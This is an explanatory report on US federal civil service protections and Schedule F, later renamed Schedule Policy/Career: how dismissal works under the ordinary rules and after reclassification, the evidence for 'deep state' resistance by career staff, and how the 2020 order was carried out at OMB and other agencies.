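# Schedule F, Schedule Policy/Career and the job protection of government experts

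## How federal staff are protected from dismissal, and how reclassification removes the protection

Schedule F was a category of United States federal jobs that President Donald Trump created by executive order in October 2020. It let the government move career officials whose work involves policy into at-will employment, where an employer can dismiss them at any time without stating a cause or facing an outside appeal. President Joe Biden abolished the category in January 2021, before any agency had moved a job into it. Trump revived it in January 2025 under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and in June 2026 he placed the first jobs in it, affecting about 8,000 employees.

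Supporters of reclassification argue that people who shape policy should answer to the elected president. Opponents argue that the government cannot recruit experts, or get honest work from them, if their superiors can dismiss them for an unwelcome answer. The same disagreement arises over any public body that depends on expert judgement, including existing and proposed government authorities for testing and licensing the most capable AI systems.

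The people at issue are career employees, whom agencies hire on merit and who normally stay when the presidency changes hands. They make up nearly all of the federal civilian workforce. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the government's employment rules, put that workforce at about 2.02 million in September 2026 in *Workforce Size & Composition* (2026), with some defence figures incomplete. Political appointees, whom an administration chooses and who normally leave with it, are far fewer. *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, from the Partnership for Public Service, puts the number of appointments open to a president at more than 4,000, compared with a few dozen to a few hundred in most advanced democracies.

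### From the spoils system to the 1978 Act

For much of the nineteenth century, federal jobs went to supporters of the party in power, and a new president often dismissed the previous president's staff. Critics called this the spoils system. In 1881 a man who had failed to get a government job shot President James Garfield, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which required agencies to fill the jobs it covered through open, competitive examinations. The Act also barred officials from dismissing employees in those jobs for refusing to give money or services to a party.

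The current dispute is partly about how much protection the reformers meant to give. In a 2024 rule that the Biden administration issued to guard against a second Schedule F, OPM described job protection as a natural extension of what Congress began in 1883. Under Trump, OPM took the opposite view. According to its *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the reformers deliberately left the civil service at will because they saw little risk of partisan dismissals once managers could no longer give the vacancy to a campaign supporter.

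The later account is largely right about the Pendleton Act itself. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, similarly concluded in *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment?* (2015) that protection against removal varied with the president in office for decades after 1883. President William McKinley required "just cause" by executive order in 1897. Congress wrote a cause requirement into law in the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912 but gave employees no right to a hearing. Veterans gained the right to appeal outside their agency in 1944, and Congress made the results of those appeals binding on agencies in 1948.

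MSPB and OPM disagree about when non-veterans gained the right to an outside appeal. MSPB credits a 1962 order by President John F. Kennedy with extending the appeal to all employees in the competitive service, while OPM dates "full" outside review for non-veterans to the 1970s. On either date, the rule that a dismissal must have a cause is much older than the outside appeal that lets most employees enforce it.

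The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 combined these pieces into one system. Congress split the Civil Service Commission, giving its management work to OPM and its appeals to the MSPB. It also wrote the rights to notice, reply and appeal into Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the part of federal law that deals with government employees.

### The classes of federal job

Most federal jobs (66.9 percent in September 2026) belong to the competitive service, which agencies fill under the standard competitive hiring rules. Nearly all the rest belong to the excepted service, which covers jobs that Congress, the president or OPM has exempted from those rules. A third, much smaller group, the Senior Executive Service, manages major programmes. It had 5,837 career members at the end of January 2026, down from 8,127 a year earlier, and 770 political members, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

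Some excepted jobs fall under lettered schedules:

| Schedule | Jobs | Do the holders normally leave with the president? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Jobs for which examinations are impracticable, such as attorneys and chaplains | No |
| B | Scientific, professional and technical jobs with basic qualification standards but no competitive examination | No |
| C | Confidential or policy-determining jobs, such as special assistants and chiefs of staff | Yes |
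| D | Students and recent graduates | No |
| E | Administrative law judges, who decide cases inside agencies | No |
| Policy/Career (formerly F) | Career jobs of a policy-influencing kind | No |
| G | Policy-making or policy-advocating jobs for political appointees, a category that dates from 2025 | Yes |

Schedule C is the largest category of political appointments that need no Senate vote. It had 1,835 people at the end of January 2026, the most in at least 40 years.

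Being in the excepted service does not by itself remove an employee's protection from dismissal. A government attorney in Schedule A who has served long enough has the same right to notice and appeal as a colleague in the competitive service. Employees lose these rights under a narrower exemption, whose effect is easiest to see by first following a dismissal to which it does not apply.

### A dismissal under the ordinary rules

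The appendix to Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), lists several "Policy Analyst" posts at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and oceans agency. Suppose that an analyst in one of these posts won her job in open competition and has held it for six years. Her manager accuses her of ignoring an instruction to rewrite a briefing. She suspects that more senior officials disliked the briefing's conclusion.

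Before the order, the manager would first have had to check whether she had served long enough to count as a protected "employee", and she had. Staff in the competitive service qualify once they finish a probationary period or complete a year of continuous service. Staff in the excepted service usually qualify after two years, or after one if they are veterans with hiring preference.

Because the charge is misconduct, the agency must use Chapter 75 of Title 5. The U.S. Code's *Actions covered* and the section after it set out the standard and the steps. The agency needs a cause, and dismissing her for it must "promote the efficiency of the service". It must give her written notice with the specific reasons at least 30 days ahead, or less if it has reasonable cause to believe she has committed a crime that carries a prison sentence. She then has at least seven days to answer, orally and in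 writing, and to submit sworn statements and documents. She may bring a lawyer at her own expense. The agency must then issue a written decision with its reasons. If the deciding official receives new and material information about the charge or the penalty and she gets no chance to respond, the agency has violated her constitutional rights.

The analyst can appeal to the MSPB once the dismissal takes effect, so she is out of work while she argues her case. As MSPB explains, the agency must prove the charge by a preponderance of the evidence (that it is more likely true than not) and show that dismissal is within the "tolerable limits of reasonableness" as a penalty. Even a well-founded dismissal is overturned if the analyst proves that the agency made a harmful procedural error or acted from a forbidden motive. If she loses, she can ask a court to review the decision, generally the Court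 of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in Washington. Some whistleblower cases may go to other appeals courts, and cases with certain discrimination claims go to federal district courts.

An outside hearing can matter a lot when the stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext. In one case that MSPB recounts, an airport security screener named Aquino reported his immediate supervisor for conduct that he believed endangered air travel. The supervisor learned of the report the same day and accused him of inattention on duty a few days later. The agency then dismissed him. The hearing showed that colleagues who had committed similar offences but had reported nobody had kept their jobs. The Board ordered the agency to cancel the dismissal.

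If the manager had complained about weak work, the agency could have chosen between Chapter 75 and Chapter 43, which Congress added in 1978 to make poor performance easier to deal with. Chapter 43 requires more before the dismissal, but makes the decision easier for the agency to defend on appeal. The agency must first warn the analyst and give her what MSPB describes as a reasonable opportunity to improve. Under the U.S. Code's *Actions based on unacceptable performance* (2024), the notice of proposed dismissal must identify specific instances of poor work and the "critical elements" of her job that each one involved, and a more senior official must normally agree to the decision. On appeal, the agency needs only "substantial evidence", enough for a reasonable person to have reached its conclusion even if others would disagree, and the Board does not review whether dismissal was too harsh.

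It is unclear whether these protections make dismissal too hard. OPM cites MSPB research in which 41 percent of supervisors were confident they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and 26 percent for poor performance. Those figures measure managers' confidence, which may be lower than the law warrants. The statutory minimum for a dismissal is 30 days, and MSPB attributes at least some of the longer cases to agencies that choose to investigate first or allow more time for a reply, so that the dismissal will withstand a challenge.

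Congress may decide whether to require cause for dismissal, but if it does, it can only shorten the steps, not abolish them. The Supreme Court settled this in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). A school board had dismissed James Loudermill for concealing an old conviction for grand larceny, without first letting him respond. The Court held that a public employee whom the law protects from dismissal without cause has a property interest in the job. The Constitution therefore guarantees the employee due process, which includes notice and a chance to respond before dismissal.

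A separate set of rules deals with motive. Congress has listed 14 prohibited personnel practices, including discrimination by political affiliation and retaliation against whistleblowers. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which is separate from the MSPB, can investigate and prosecute all of them, according to OSC's *Prohibited Personnel Practices Overview*. If OSC finds a violation and the employer will not correct it, OSC can ask the MSPB to order a correction. Employees who are too new to appeal under Chapter 75 can still use this route if they hold a "covered position".

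### The exemption

The analyst has the protections described above only if the government has not formally classed the job as "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating" in character. OPM calls such a job a policy-influencing position. *Definitions; application* (2022), which is section 7511 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, excludes people in these jobs from the Chapter 75 protections. It also excludes other groups, including whole agencies such as the Central Intelligence Agency.

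Congress did not define the phrase, but it did specify who may apply it. The president may apply it to jobs the president has excepted from the competitive service, OPM to jobs OPM has excepted, and the president or an agency head to jobs Congress has excepted by statute. Schedule Policy/Career rests on the first of these powers, which was not in the 1978 text. Congress added it in 1990, in the same law that extended appeal rights to most of the excepted service.

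Nearly the same words appear in the U.S. Code at section 2302, where they exclude a job from the "covered positions" that the list of prohibited practices protects. Chapter 43 has no such exclusion, but the Congressional Research Service (CRS), in *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), notes that Congress authorised OPM to create one by regulation. A single finding about the character of a job can therefore remove all three protections, though removing those in chapter 43 also requires an OPM regulation.

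Before 2020 the exemption hardly mattered to career staff because, as OPM concedes in its 2026 rule, earlier administrations had applied it only to political appointments, mainly those in Schedule C. The two administrations dispute whether that practice reflected the law. In 2024 OPM concluded that Congress had meant the phrase for appointees who have no expectation of staying beyond the president who chose them, and it wrote that reading into regulation, which the 2026 rule repealed. The wording of section 7511 gives the newer reading some support, since it refers to the character of a position and does not specify whether the holder is a career employee. The older reading is supported by four decades in which no administration used the phrase any other way.

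### The same dismissal after reclassification

Trump's order gave agency heads seven days to tell employees that their jobs had moved. The analyst keeps her desk, duties and title. If her manager now makes the same accusation about the briefing, this is what remains of the procedure:

| Step under the ordinary rules | After reclassification |
|---|---|
| A cause that promotes the efficiency of the service | Gone: the agency needs no stated cause |
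| 30 days' written notice with reasons | Gone |
| At least seven days to answer, with a lawyer | Gone |
| A written decision with reasons | Gone |
| For poor work, a warning and a chance to improve | Gone: OPM's 2026 rule excludes her from Chapter 43 |
| Appeal to the MSPB | Gone, even though she had the right before |
| Review in the Federal Circuit | Gone in practice: the Board makes no ruling on the merits for the court to review |
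| Complaint to the OSC about a forbidden motive | The statutory right goes; her agency's internal rules take its place |

The analyst probably cannot sue in an ordinary court instead. In *United States v. Fausto* (1988), the Supreme Court treated the 1978 system as complete, so an employee whom Congress had excluded from it could not bring the same grievance elsewhere. Her constitutional right to a hearing is also in doubt, because *Loudermill* based that right on the requirement of cause for dismissal. She could argue that she had that protection for six years and the government owed her a hearing before removing it, but CRS considers her property interest "less clear" if the reclassification stands.

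She keeps some protections. Agencies must still fill her post on merit, and she need not personally support the president. Trump's orders forbid dismissal for party affiliation or whistleblowing. The First Amendment also bars public employers from punishing partisanship, except in jobs where party affiliation is an appropriate requirement. OPM compares her position to that of most private-sector workers, and expects the vast majority of people in the new schedule to notice no change. That may well be true for employees whose agencies never try to dismiss them. But if she were dismissed after a dispute with her manager, she would have to prove that the reason was a forbidden one, without a written decision to argue against. Previously, the agency had to prove its reason to someone outside the agency.

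### Heads of agencies and their staff

Officials also fall into constitutional classes, which affect how far Congress may protect them from dismissal. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, hold significant authority, and the president appoints them with the Senate's consent. Inferior officers also hold significant authority but work under supervision, and Congress may let the president, the courts or the heads of departments appoint them. Everyone else is an employee, a class the Constitution does not mention. An analyst who drafts briefings and cannot make binding decisions would ordinarily be an employee.

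In *The Constitutionality of the Civil Service*, the law professor Nicholas Bednar (2026) traces a long line of rulings that let Congress protect the lower two classes, inferior officers and employees. In the nineteenth-century case *United States v. Perkins*, the Supreme Court upheld limits on removing a naval cadet-engineer, who was an inferior officer. In its 2026 rule, OPM contends that Congress may not protect inferior officers who have substantive policy-making or administrative authority, and perhaps may not protect employees who meaningfully shape policy. Bednar objects that OPM counts so many managers, attorneys and adjudicators as such officers that only the most routine jobs would stay protected.

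These classes help to distinguish two protections that people often call "independence". Leadership insulation legally protects an agency's head or board members from being dismissed by the president without cause. Staff-level insulation legally protects the agency's career employees from being dismissed for political reasons or without cause. An agency can have one without the other. NOAA's head is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss at will, but until June 2026 the analyst beneath him could make the agency prove its case for a dismissal. Congress could also create a board whose members the president cannot dismiss and let that board dismiss its own experts at will.

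The two protections are still connected, because the MSPB enforces the rules for staff. Its three members are principal officers, and the president can now dismiss them at will.

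## The "deep state" claim and the evidence that career staff resist presidents

Donald Trump often complained that a "deep state" of career officials was determined to undermine his presidency. The phrase suggests a hidden group that holds power whoever wins elections. Those who turned the complaint into a case for reclassification make a more modest claim. James Sherk, who served on Trump's White House Domestic Policy Council from 2017 to 2021, made it in the America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp* (2025, updating a 2022 edition), which draws on interviews with former political appointees. He concluded that a "significant minority" of career staff withhold information, delay work or refuse it when they dislike a policy, and that job protection lets them do so. By his account, faithful staff were a majority or near-majority in most agencies, but most staff were hostile in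 a few, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

In its 2026 rule, OPM took much the same position and credited Sherk's account. It agreed that most federal employees do their jobs faithfully, but it called resistance "widespread". OPM's theory relies on the principal-agent problem from economics and political science, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who has different aims and knows more about the work. A president cannot watch thousands of officials, so they have room to pursue their own aims, which does not require a conspiracy.

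Trump has justified his orders mostly by citing poor performance rather than resistance to presidents. In 2020 he cited the difficulty of dismissing poor performers. In 2025 he added a sentence about career staff "resisting and undermining" their leaders, but in the June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, he returned to misconduct and poor performance. Evidence that managers have trouble dismissing poor performers doesn't show whether officials defy presidents.

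### Reported cases from Trump's first term

Sherk kept his interviewees anonymous to protect them, and his account of an agency may rest on a single appointee. His cases therefore give one side's view, and some have much more outside confirmation than others.

One case began in 2016, when an Asian-American group asked the Justice Department to investigate admissions at Yale and other universities. The complaint went to the Educational Opportunities Section of the Civil Rights Division. According to Sherk's report for the America First Policy Institute, it stalled because the section's career staff did not support it. When appointees later asked for eight lawyers to take Yale to court, the career staff said none of them would work on the case, so the department assembled a team from other offices. The Office of Personnel Management (2025), in its proposal for the new rule, confirmed from public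 records that no career lawyer from the section had appeared in the case. Their absence is consistent with a refusal but does not establish the reason. Sherk also reports that the section's career deputy disagreed with the investigation but oversaw it on appointees' instructions.

Trump's appointees at the Education Department wanted a rule under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education, on how schools and colleges should treat students accused of sexual misconduct. They told Sherk that career staff produced "completely unusable" drafts, so they wrote nearly all of it themselves. Some critics doubted this account. The department then stated, in a formal comment on OPM's proposed Schedule Policy/Career rule, that career employees had not helped constructively, and OPM treated the comment as settling the dispute. Trump's appointees were running the department again by then,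 so the confirmation was hardly independent. The comment is reasonable evidence of who wrote the Title IX rule, but it is harder to know whether the staff wrote bad drafts on purpose or honestly doubted that the policy could survive in court.

Trump froze federal hiring soon after taking office in January 2017. Appointees told the America First Policy Institute that career staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had falsified personnel records by crossing out later start dates with a marker pen and writing in January 19, the day before Trump's inauguration. Sherk calls the people whose dates were changed new hires in his summary, but members of advisory committees in his fuller account. If the story is true, the department could have dismissed the staff responsible under the ordinary rules.

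Sherk's account of a leak at the General Services Administration, which oversees most federal building construction, is more specific. In December 2019 the agency's career lawyers received a draft order on making federal buildings more traditional in style. The draft appeared in the press two months later. The agency determined that a career lawyer had given a paper copy to its chief architect, also a career employee, who scanned it and emailed it to outsiders. The architect resigned in protest a week later. The threat of dismissal would probably not have stopped someone who was ready to give up the job.

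The people accused in these four cases were career employees. But Trump's own appointees resisted him more visibly, according to Pfiffner (2022) in *President Trump and the Shallow State*. Pfiffner examined appointees in the White House, the cabinet, the military and the intelligence agencies, and concluded that their resistance was at a level unprecedented in the modern presidency. Ingber (2023) discusses an earlier example of resistance by an appointee, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's efforts to constrain the use of force in Richard Nixon's last days as president.

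At-will employment lets a president replace political appointees at any time, but it does not guarantee their obedience. Lewis and Richardson (2022) used surveys of federal executives, covering two presidencies and hundreds of agencies, to study when appointees do what the president wants. The president's own choices helped predict whether they did, as did the agency's long-standing design and culture.

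### What the surveys measure

Trump supported his June 2026 order with two sets of survey figures. One, which OPM also cites, covers supervisors' confidence that they could remove someone for serious misconduct. It comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Remedying Unacceptable Employee Performance in the Federal Civil Service* (2019), which draws on a 2016 survey of 13,058 supervisors, managers and executives. In that survey, 41 percent were confident they could, 42 percent were not and 16 percent were unsure.

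The Board asked the supervisors who lacked confidence what obstacles they faced. Of these, 81 percent said their agency's culture was an obstacle to at least some extent, 79 percent said the same of weak support from management, and 77 percent of the quality of human resources staff. Sixty-three percent cited their own poor understanding of the process. At-will employment would simplify that process, but it would not make senior managers more supportive. However, a cautious culture may be a response to the law. OPM quotes a supervisor at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, who told auditors that managers were "scared that the employees will sue us".

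The order also cites a finding that two-thirds of senior executives say their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers. It appears to come from the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2015), to which 3,551 executives responded in late 2014. A low dismissal rate can be misleading because poor performers also leave in other ways. In the Board's data, as reported by FEDweek, 57 percent of supervisors whose poor performer had left said the employee chose to go. Both surveys took place before Trump first became president, and the figures he cited concern ordinary discipline, so they support his complaint about dismissals but are not evidence for or against the "deep state" claim.

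One poll in OPM's evidence bears directly on whether employees would obey a president. The Napolitan Institute's *Federal Managers Are Evenly Divided* (2025) reports an online poll of 500 federal employees from December 2024. Asked what they would do if Trump gave a legal order they considered bad policy, 45 percent said they would follow it and 46 percent said they would do what they thought was right. Among those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 17 percent said they would follow the order and 69 percent said they would not. Even among Trump voters, 19 percent said they would not.

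These answers should worry anyone who expects career staff to carry out lawful policy. But they are weaker evidence than OPM suggests for its inference that a plurality of senior employees "would subvert" directives they opposed. A one-point gap in a poll of 500 people is too small to establish a plurality. The pollsters called their respondents managers but selected them by employer, salary (at least $75,000) and residence in the Washington area, so many may have neither supervised anyone nor shaped policy. The question was also hypothetical, and people who say they would do what they think is right may mean anything from arguing with a superior to resigning.

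In early results from the Partnership for Public Service's *Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2020), based on 992 federal executives, 97 percent considered it important in their job to support their agency's mission, and 72 percent said the same of influencing policies that mattered to them. Officials who want to influence policy may give frank advice or obstruct, and these percentages do not distinguish between the two.

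### Procurement officers under a president of the other party

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) provides the best systematic evidence, and it measures officials' work instead of their opinions. The study matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. The share of Democrats in the career service stayed nearly constant whichever party held the White House, so every change of president left many officials working for a party they did not support.

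To see whether this affected performance, the economists studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who select and monitor government contractors. They compared each officer's contracts from years when the president belonged to the officer's party with the same officer's contracts from other years. This removes fixed differences between officers, such as talent, so the result doesn't simply reflect which kinds of people register as Democrats or Republicans.

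Under a president of the other party, cost overruns on an officer's contracts rose by about 1 percent of a contract's initial value, or about 6 percent of the average overrun. For a $1 million contract, that implies an average overrun of around $170,000 and about $10,000 more from the mismatch. The effect was concentrated in large contracts with uncertain outcomes, where an officer's effort matters most. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late under a mismatch. The pattern appeared both when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush and when Trump succeeded Obama, so it is not limited to Democrats or to Trump's presidency.

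Sherk and OPM both cite this research in support of the resistance claim. The findings do show a drawback of a protected, politically mixed workforce. But the economists found signs of lower morale, with employees reporting less effort and less attachment to their agency's mission when the other party held the White House. They found no evidence that agencies had given officers who didn't share the president's party harder work or held back their careers. Monitoring a contractor a little less closely is quite different from setting out to defeat a president's policy. Procurement officers also do a different job from the policy staff whom Trump wants to reclassify, so the effect may not be the same size among those staff.

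### Objection, refusal, slow work and sabotage

Arguments about the "deep state" often treat four kinds of behaviour as one. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and at-will employment would affect them differently.

Officials on both sides say they want candid objection, which means telling a superior that a policy is unlawful, unworkable or unwise. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that staff may disagree with a president's priorities but may not "actively thwart" them (Bravender, 2026, *Trump rule aims to ease firings of feds who ‘thwart’ him*). The America First Policy Institute even credits liberal lawyers at the Labor Department with improving Trump's rules, because they raised every objection the rules would later face. Appointees called this "red teaming", though they complained that many of the objections were specious.

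The advocates sometimes count objection as resistance. In one of Sherk's examples, appointees asked a career lawyer at the Justice Department for a memo justifying guidance on state voting rules, and the lawyer wrote that the guidance had no legal basis. The Supreme Court later took a different view of the law, but the lawyer was still giving advice, even if the advice was mistaken. OPM's examples of resistance include a news report that NOAA staff kept issuing reports at odds with the administration's policies. The accuracy of those reports seems to matter more than whether they agreed with policy.

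At-will employment could easily deter this kind of candour, because superiors know whom to blame when someone objects openly. The Federal News Network commentary *The campaign against federal workers turns ominous* (2026) predicts that people who must guard what they say will be less open and take less initiative. What happened in governments that changed their staff's job protection is a better test than this forecast.

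According to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders*, the law bars agencies from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for refusing an unlawful order. Staff in Schedule Policy/Career must rely on their agency's internal rules instead. None of the surveys or studies above counts such refusals, so this evidence doesn't show how common they are.

It can be difficult to decide which orders are unlawful. In early 2025 an administrative judge at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, emailed the whole agency to say she would not help carry out Trump's "illegal executive orders". OPM calls this resistance based on personal views, and argues that line employees have no authority to decide whether policy is constitutional. Several critics replied that she believed the orders were illegal. Her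 belief does not make them illegal, and a refusal based on a mistake about the law is insubordination, for which agencies can already dismiss people.

The evidence of resistance is strongest for slow work. The America First Policy Institute cites research by Brian Feinstein and Abby Wood, who found that agencies take longer to change policy when conservative appointees lead liberal staff. The delays in complex procurement contracts are consistent with that finding. Individual cases are harder to judge. In autumn 2017, appointees at the Labor Department asked for a draft rule that a unit of 10 to 15 people had worked on since Trump took office. The staff promised it for the following March. The appointees calculated that this came to one line of text per person per day, and one guessed that a good private lawyer could finish in two or three weeks. The calculation leaves out the research and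 review that a regulation needs, so it is better evidence of the appointees' frustration than of deliberate delay by the staff.

Reclassification would make the most difference in cases of deliberate delay. Sherk observes that hostile staff tend to accept unwelcome assignments and then delay them, because refusing outright would give the agency grounds to dismiss them. Such delay is hard to prove to an outside board, and under at-will employment a manager would not have to prove it. But nobody outside the agency would then correct a manager who mistook slow work on a hard task for deliberate delay.

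Sabotage covers acts such as falsifying records or deliberately losing a court case. The America First Policy Institute calls legal sabotage probably the most effective tactic. It notes that agencies usually win about two-thirds of procedural challenges to new rules, whereas opponents overturned most of the Trump rules they challenged. Agencies would have the same record if the rules were poorly prepared, even with loyal lawyers defending them. The evidence for sabotage is therefore a small number of allegations, some serious, with little outside confirmation. Reclassification would make it easier to dismiss saboteurs once they were caught, but it would not make them more likely to be caught, and people who expect to stay hidden have less reason to fear dismissal.

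### Whether officials should answer to the president or to the law

The case for making policy staff answer to the president rests on accountability to voters, and it does not depend on how many staff misbehave. The Constitution vests executive power in the president, and only the president and vice president are elected nationally. Federal law is so extensive that presidents must delegate most decisions to career staff, who partly decide what a policy is when they fill in its details. Voters who dislike a cabinet secretary's choices can punish the president who appointed the secretary, but they have no such remedy against a career official. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Anthony Fauci, who became head of the government's infectious disease institute in 1984 and kept the post under seven presidents.

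On this view, officials who quietly substitute their own judgement for the president's deny citizens the change they voted for. Voters also can no longer tell whether the president or the staff is responsible for a failure. In *OPM’s Final “Schedule Policy/Career” Rule is Published*, written for the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, Bannan (2026) likens such officials to a "Fourth Branch" of government. The argument applies to presidents of both parties, but Republicans probably face more resistance. Sherk cites figures from Spenkuch and colleagues showing that about half of career employees were Democrats in 2019 and 27 percent were Republicans.

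The public seems to sympathize with both sides. In a spring 2026 survey reported by Government Executive (2026), 76 percent of respondents agreed that a nonpartisan civil service is important for a strong democracy, and 38 percent agreed that presidents should have the right to fill any government job with people who share their policies. At least 14 percent must have agreed with both statements.

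The main reply is that voters elect Congress too. Congress created the agencies and chose the purposes for which they spend money. Winning an election does not turn a president's agenda into law, and the Constitution requires the president to execute the laws faithfully. Federal employees swear to discharge the duties of their office, which, as Brookings points out, requires them to follow the law under every administration. An official who ignores a statute to please the president therefore overrides the elected representatives who passed it.

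This reply justifies refusing unlawful orders and objecting to doubtful ones, but not working slowly on a lawful policy. Congress often leaves choices to agencies, and career staff have no better claim to make those choices than the president's appointees do, so the democratic argument seems right to me in those cases.

Even if career staff have a duty to obey, dismissing them without a stated cause needs a separate justification. One critic of the 2026 rule objected that OPM had not identified a single case in which the administration faced actual resistance and found the existing procedures inadequate. OPM answered that resistance was widespread and that this showed the procedures had failed. In saying so, OPM assumed much of what the critic disputed.

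A middle course would let presidents remove policy staff they could not work with, while still requiring a stated reason and a chance to answer it. In *Leonard v. Douglas* (1963), a federal appeals court let an agency dismiss an employee in a policy-making post because his superiors did not consider him suitable to advance their policies. The court accepted this as a cause that promoted the efficiency of the service. A case that the Office of Personnel Management describes suggests that agencies cannot rely on this ruling at present. The head of the National Council on Disability swore that its executive director held a policy-making post and had lost the agency's confidence, but the MSPB ordered the agency to take her back.

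## The 2020 Schedule F order and its reversal

Trump signed Executive Order 13957 on October 21, 2020, thirteen days before the election he lost to Biden. The order, *Creating Schedule F in the Excepted Service* (2020), added a sixth lettered schedule to the excepted service, for career jobs that influence policy. During the 93 days it was in force, one agency won approval to move about two-thirds of its staff to Schedule F, but Biden took office before it had moved anyone.

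### The terms of the order

Trump relied mainly on two sections of Title 5. Section 3302 lets a president exempt jobs from the competitive service where "conditions of good administration" warrant it. Section 7511 contains the exemption from Chapter 75 protections. Trump declared that good administration required both exemptions, so that agencies could choose these staff more freely and remove poor performers faster. Agencies would no longer have to hold competitive examinations for these jobs, and would follow the usual preference for veterans only "as far as administratively feasible".

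The order's legal basis was firmer for hiring than for dismissal. Under Biden, OPM's *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024) noted that section 3302 belongs to a part of the law about examining and appointing staff. Section 7511 covers dismissal, but it requires someone to determine that a job is of a policy-influencing character. OPM objected that Trump had created the exception before anyone had made that determination, and had left agencies to find jobs that fit it, but it took no position on whether the order was unlawful.

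A job belonged in Schedule F if it was policy-influencing and its holder did not normally leave when the president did. The second condition separated Schedule F from Schedule C. The order did not affect the Senior Executive Service.

Trump asked agency heads to give "particular consideration" to jobs with any of these duties:

- taking a substantive part in advocating, developing or formulating policy, especially by drafting regulations or guidance or by doing policy work in an office that mainly deals with policy;
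- supervising attorneys;
- exercising substantial discretion over how the agency carries out its legal functions;
- viewing, circulating or otherwise working with non-public policy proposals, while either working in the agency's executive secretariat or regularly working with an appointee of the president or agency head who is paid at grade 13 or above on the General Schedule (the main federal pay scale, whose top grade is 15);
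- negotiating with unions on the agency's behalf.

The duty of working with non-public proposals was the widest, because it covered people who handled policy documents without influencing what was in them.

Two days later OPM's acting director widened the agencies' discretion further. Rigas (2020) wrote in *Instructions on Implementing Schedule F* that the listed duties were only "guideposts". Agencies could propose jobs with none of them, and OPM could refuse jobs with several. Agencies had to justify each choice from a statute, a regulation or an internal document such as the job description, and the qualities of the person in the job were irrelevant. Rigas's reason was constitutional. In 1915 the Supreme Court had held that people are entitled to a hearing when the government singles out a few of them, but not when it applies a policy to a general class. By classifying jobs regardless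 of who held them, OPM hoped to avoid owing anyone a hearing.

Agency heads had 90 days to make a preliminary review of which jobs belonged in Schedule F. The deadline was January 19, 2021, the day before the inauguration. They had until May 19 to finish the review, and then had to repeat it every year. To move most jobs into the schedule, they had to petition OPM, which made the final decision. For jobs that Congress had excepted from the competitive service, an agency head could decide alone and publish the decision in the Federal Register. Trump also told agencies to ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which oversees relations with federal unions, whether staff in the new schedule should leave their bargaining units.

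### The Office of Management and Budget's list

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and reviews other agencies' regulations, was the first to petition. A former OPM official later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the administration wanted OMB to set an example for other agencies. GAO's *Agency Responses and Perspectives on Former Executive Order* (2022) is the fullest account of what agencies did.

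OMB's director, Russell Vought (2020), sent OPM a list of 129 positions on November 20 and added 11 more on January 5. OPM approved 136 of the 140 three days later. A "position" here is a job description that several people may share, so the approved list covered 415 employees, or 68 percent of OMB's workforce.

Most of the employees did work that plainly influenced policy. About 87 percent were at grade 13 or above, and three-quarters worked in program examination, digital services or policy analysis. Program examiners, for instance, analyse major policy issues for the budget and defend their recommendations. Whether such people should lose their job protection is still a fair question.

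The case for including some of the other jobs was much weaker. The National Treasury Employees Union obtained more than 200 pages of OMB's records and released them in February 2024. They include Vought's petition, which gave a justification for each job. One was a grade 10 office manager, who summarized incoming correspondence and combined replies from different units. Vought argued that preparing material for the director "may constitute" working with an appointee, and that the job was confidential either way.

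Another was a support services specialist, who bought equipment, advised on the use of office space and arranged access for visitors. The petition counted the specialist's purchasing records as non-public policy material. An information technology specialist qualified partly by writing policies for a budget database, and a human resources specialist by developing policies for OMB's own recruitment. These justifications treat an office's internal rules as government policy, which would mean that almost anyone who writes procedures for colleagues has a policy-making job.

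The union's president, Doreen Greenwald, said that OMB had stretched the definition "to the point of absurdity" and that the same approach could cover tens of thousands of frontline staff, as Federal Times reported in *Trump's White House pushed Schedule F to the extreme, union says* (2024). OPM's handling of the petition partly supports her complaint. It rejected no position for having too little to do with policy, and it turned down only four, those of a policy analyst, two program examiners and a legislative analyst, because the holders were trainees in a programme for graduates.

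Other agencies might not have listed as large a share of their staff. One person GAO interviewed thought that OMB's figure reflected its unusual role as an adviser to the president.

### What other agencies did

Only one other agency petitioned before the order fell. Thirteen more told OPM's leadership how far they had got:

| Agency | Jobs identified | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | 136 positions, covering 68 percent of employees | Approved January 8 |
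| International Boundary and Water Commission | 5 of 234 employees | Petitioned January 19; no decision |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | More than half of positions | Draft sent to OPM for comment |
| Environmental Protection Agency, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Federal Trade Commission, OPM | About 10 percent of positions or less in each | Still under review |
| Treasury, National Endowment for the Humanities | None in the preliminary review | Final answer still to come |
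| Six others, including the National Archives and the National Transportation Safety Board | None | Decided not to petition |

Some of this variation is to be expected, because agencies do different work. But the criteria could also give different results within one agency. A personnel chief told GAO that he or she had found only senior managers eligible. The agency's leaders read the criteria more broadly and ordered a second review, which added jobs at lower grades.

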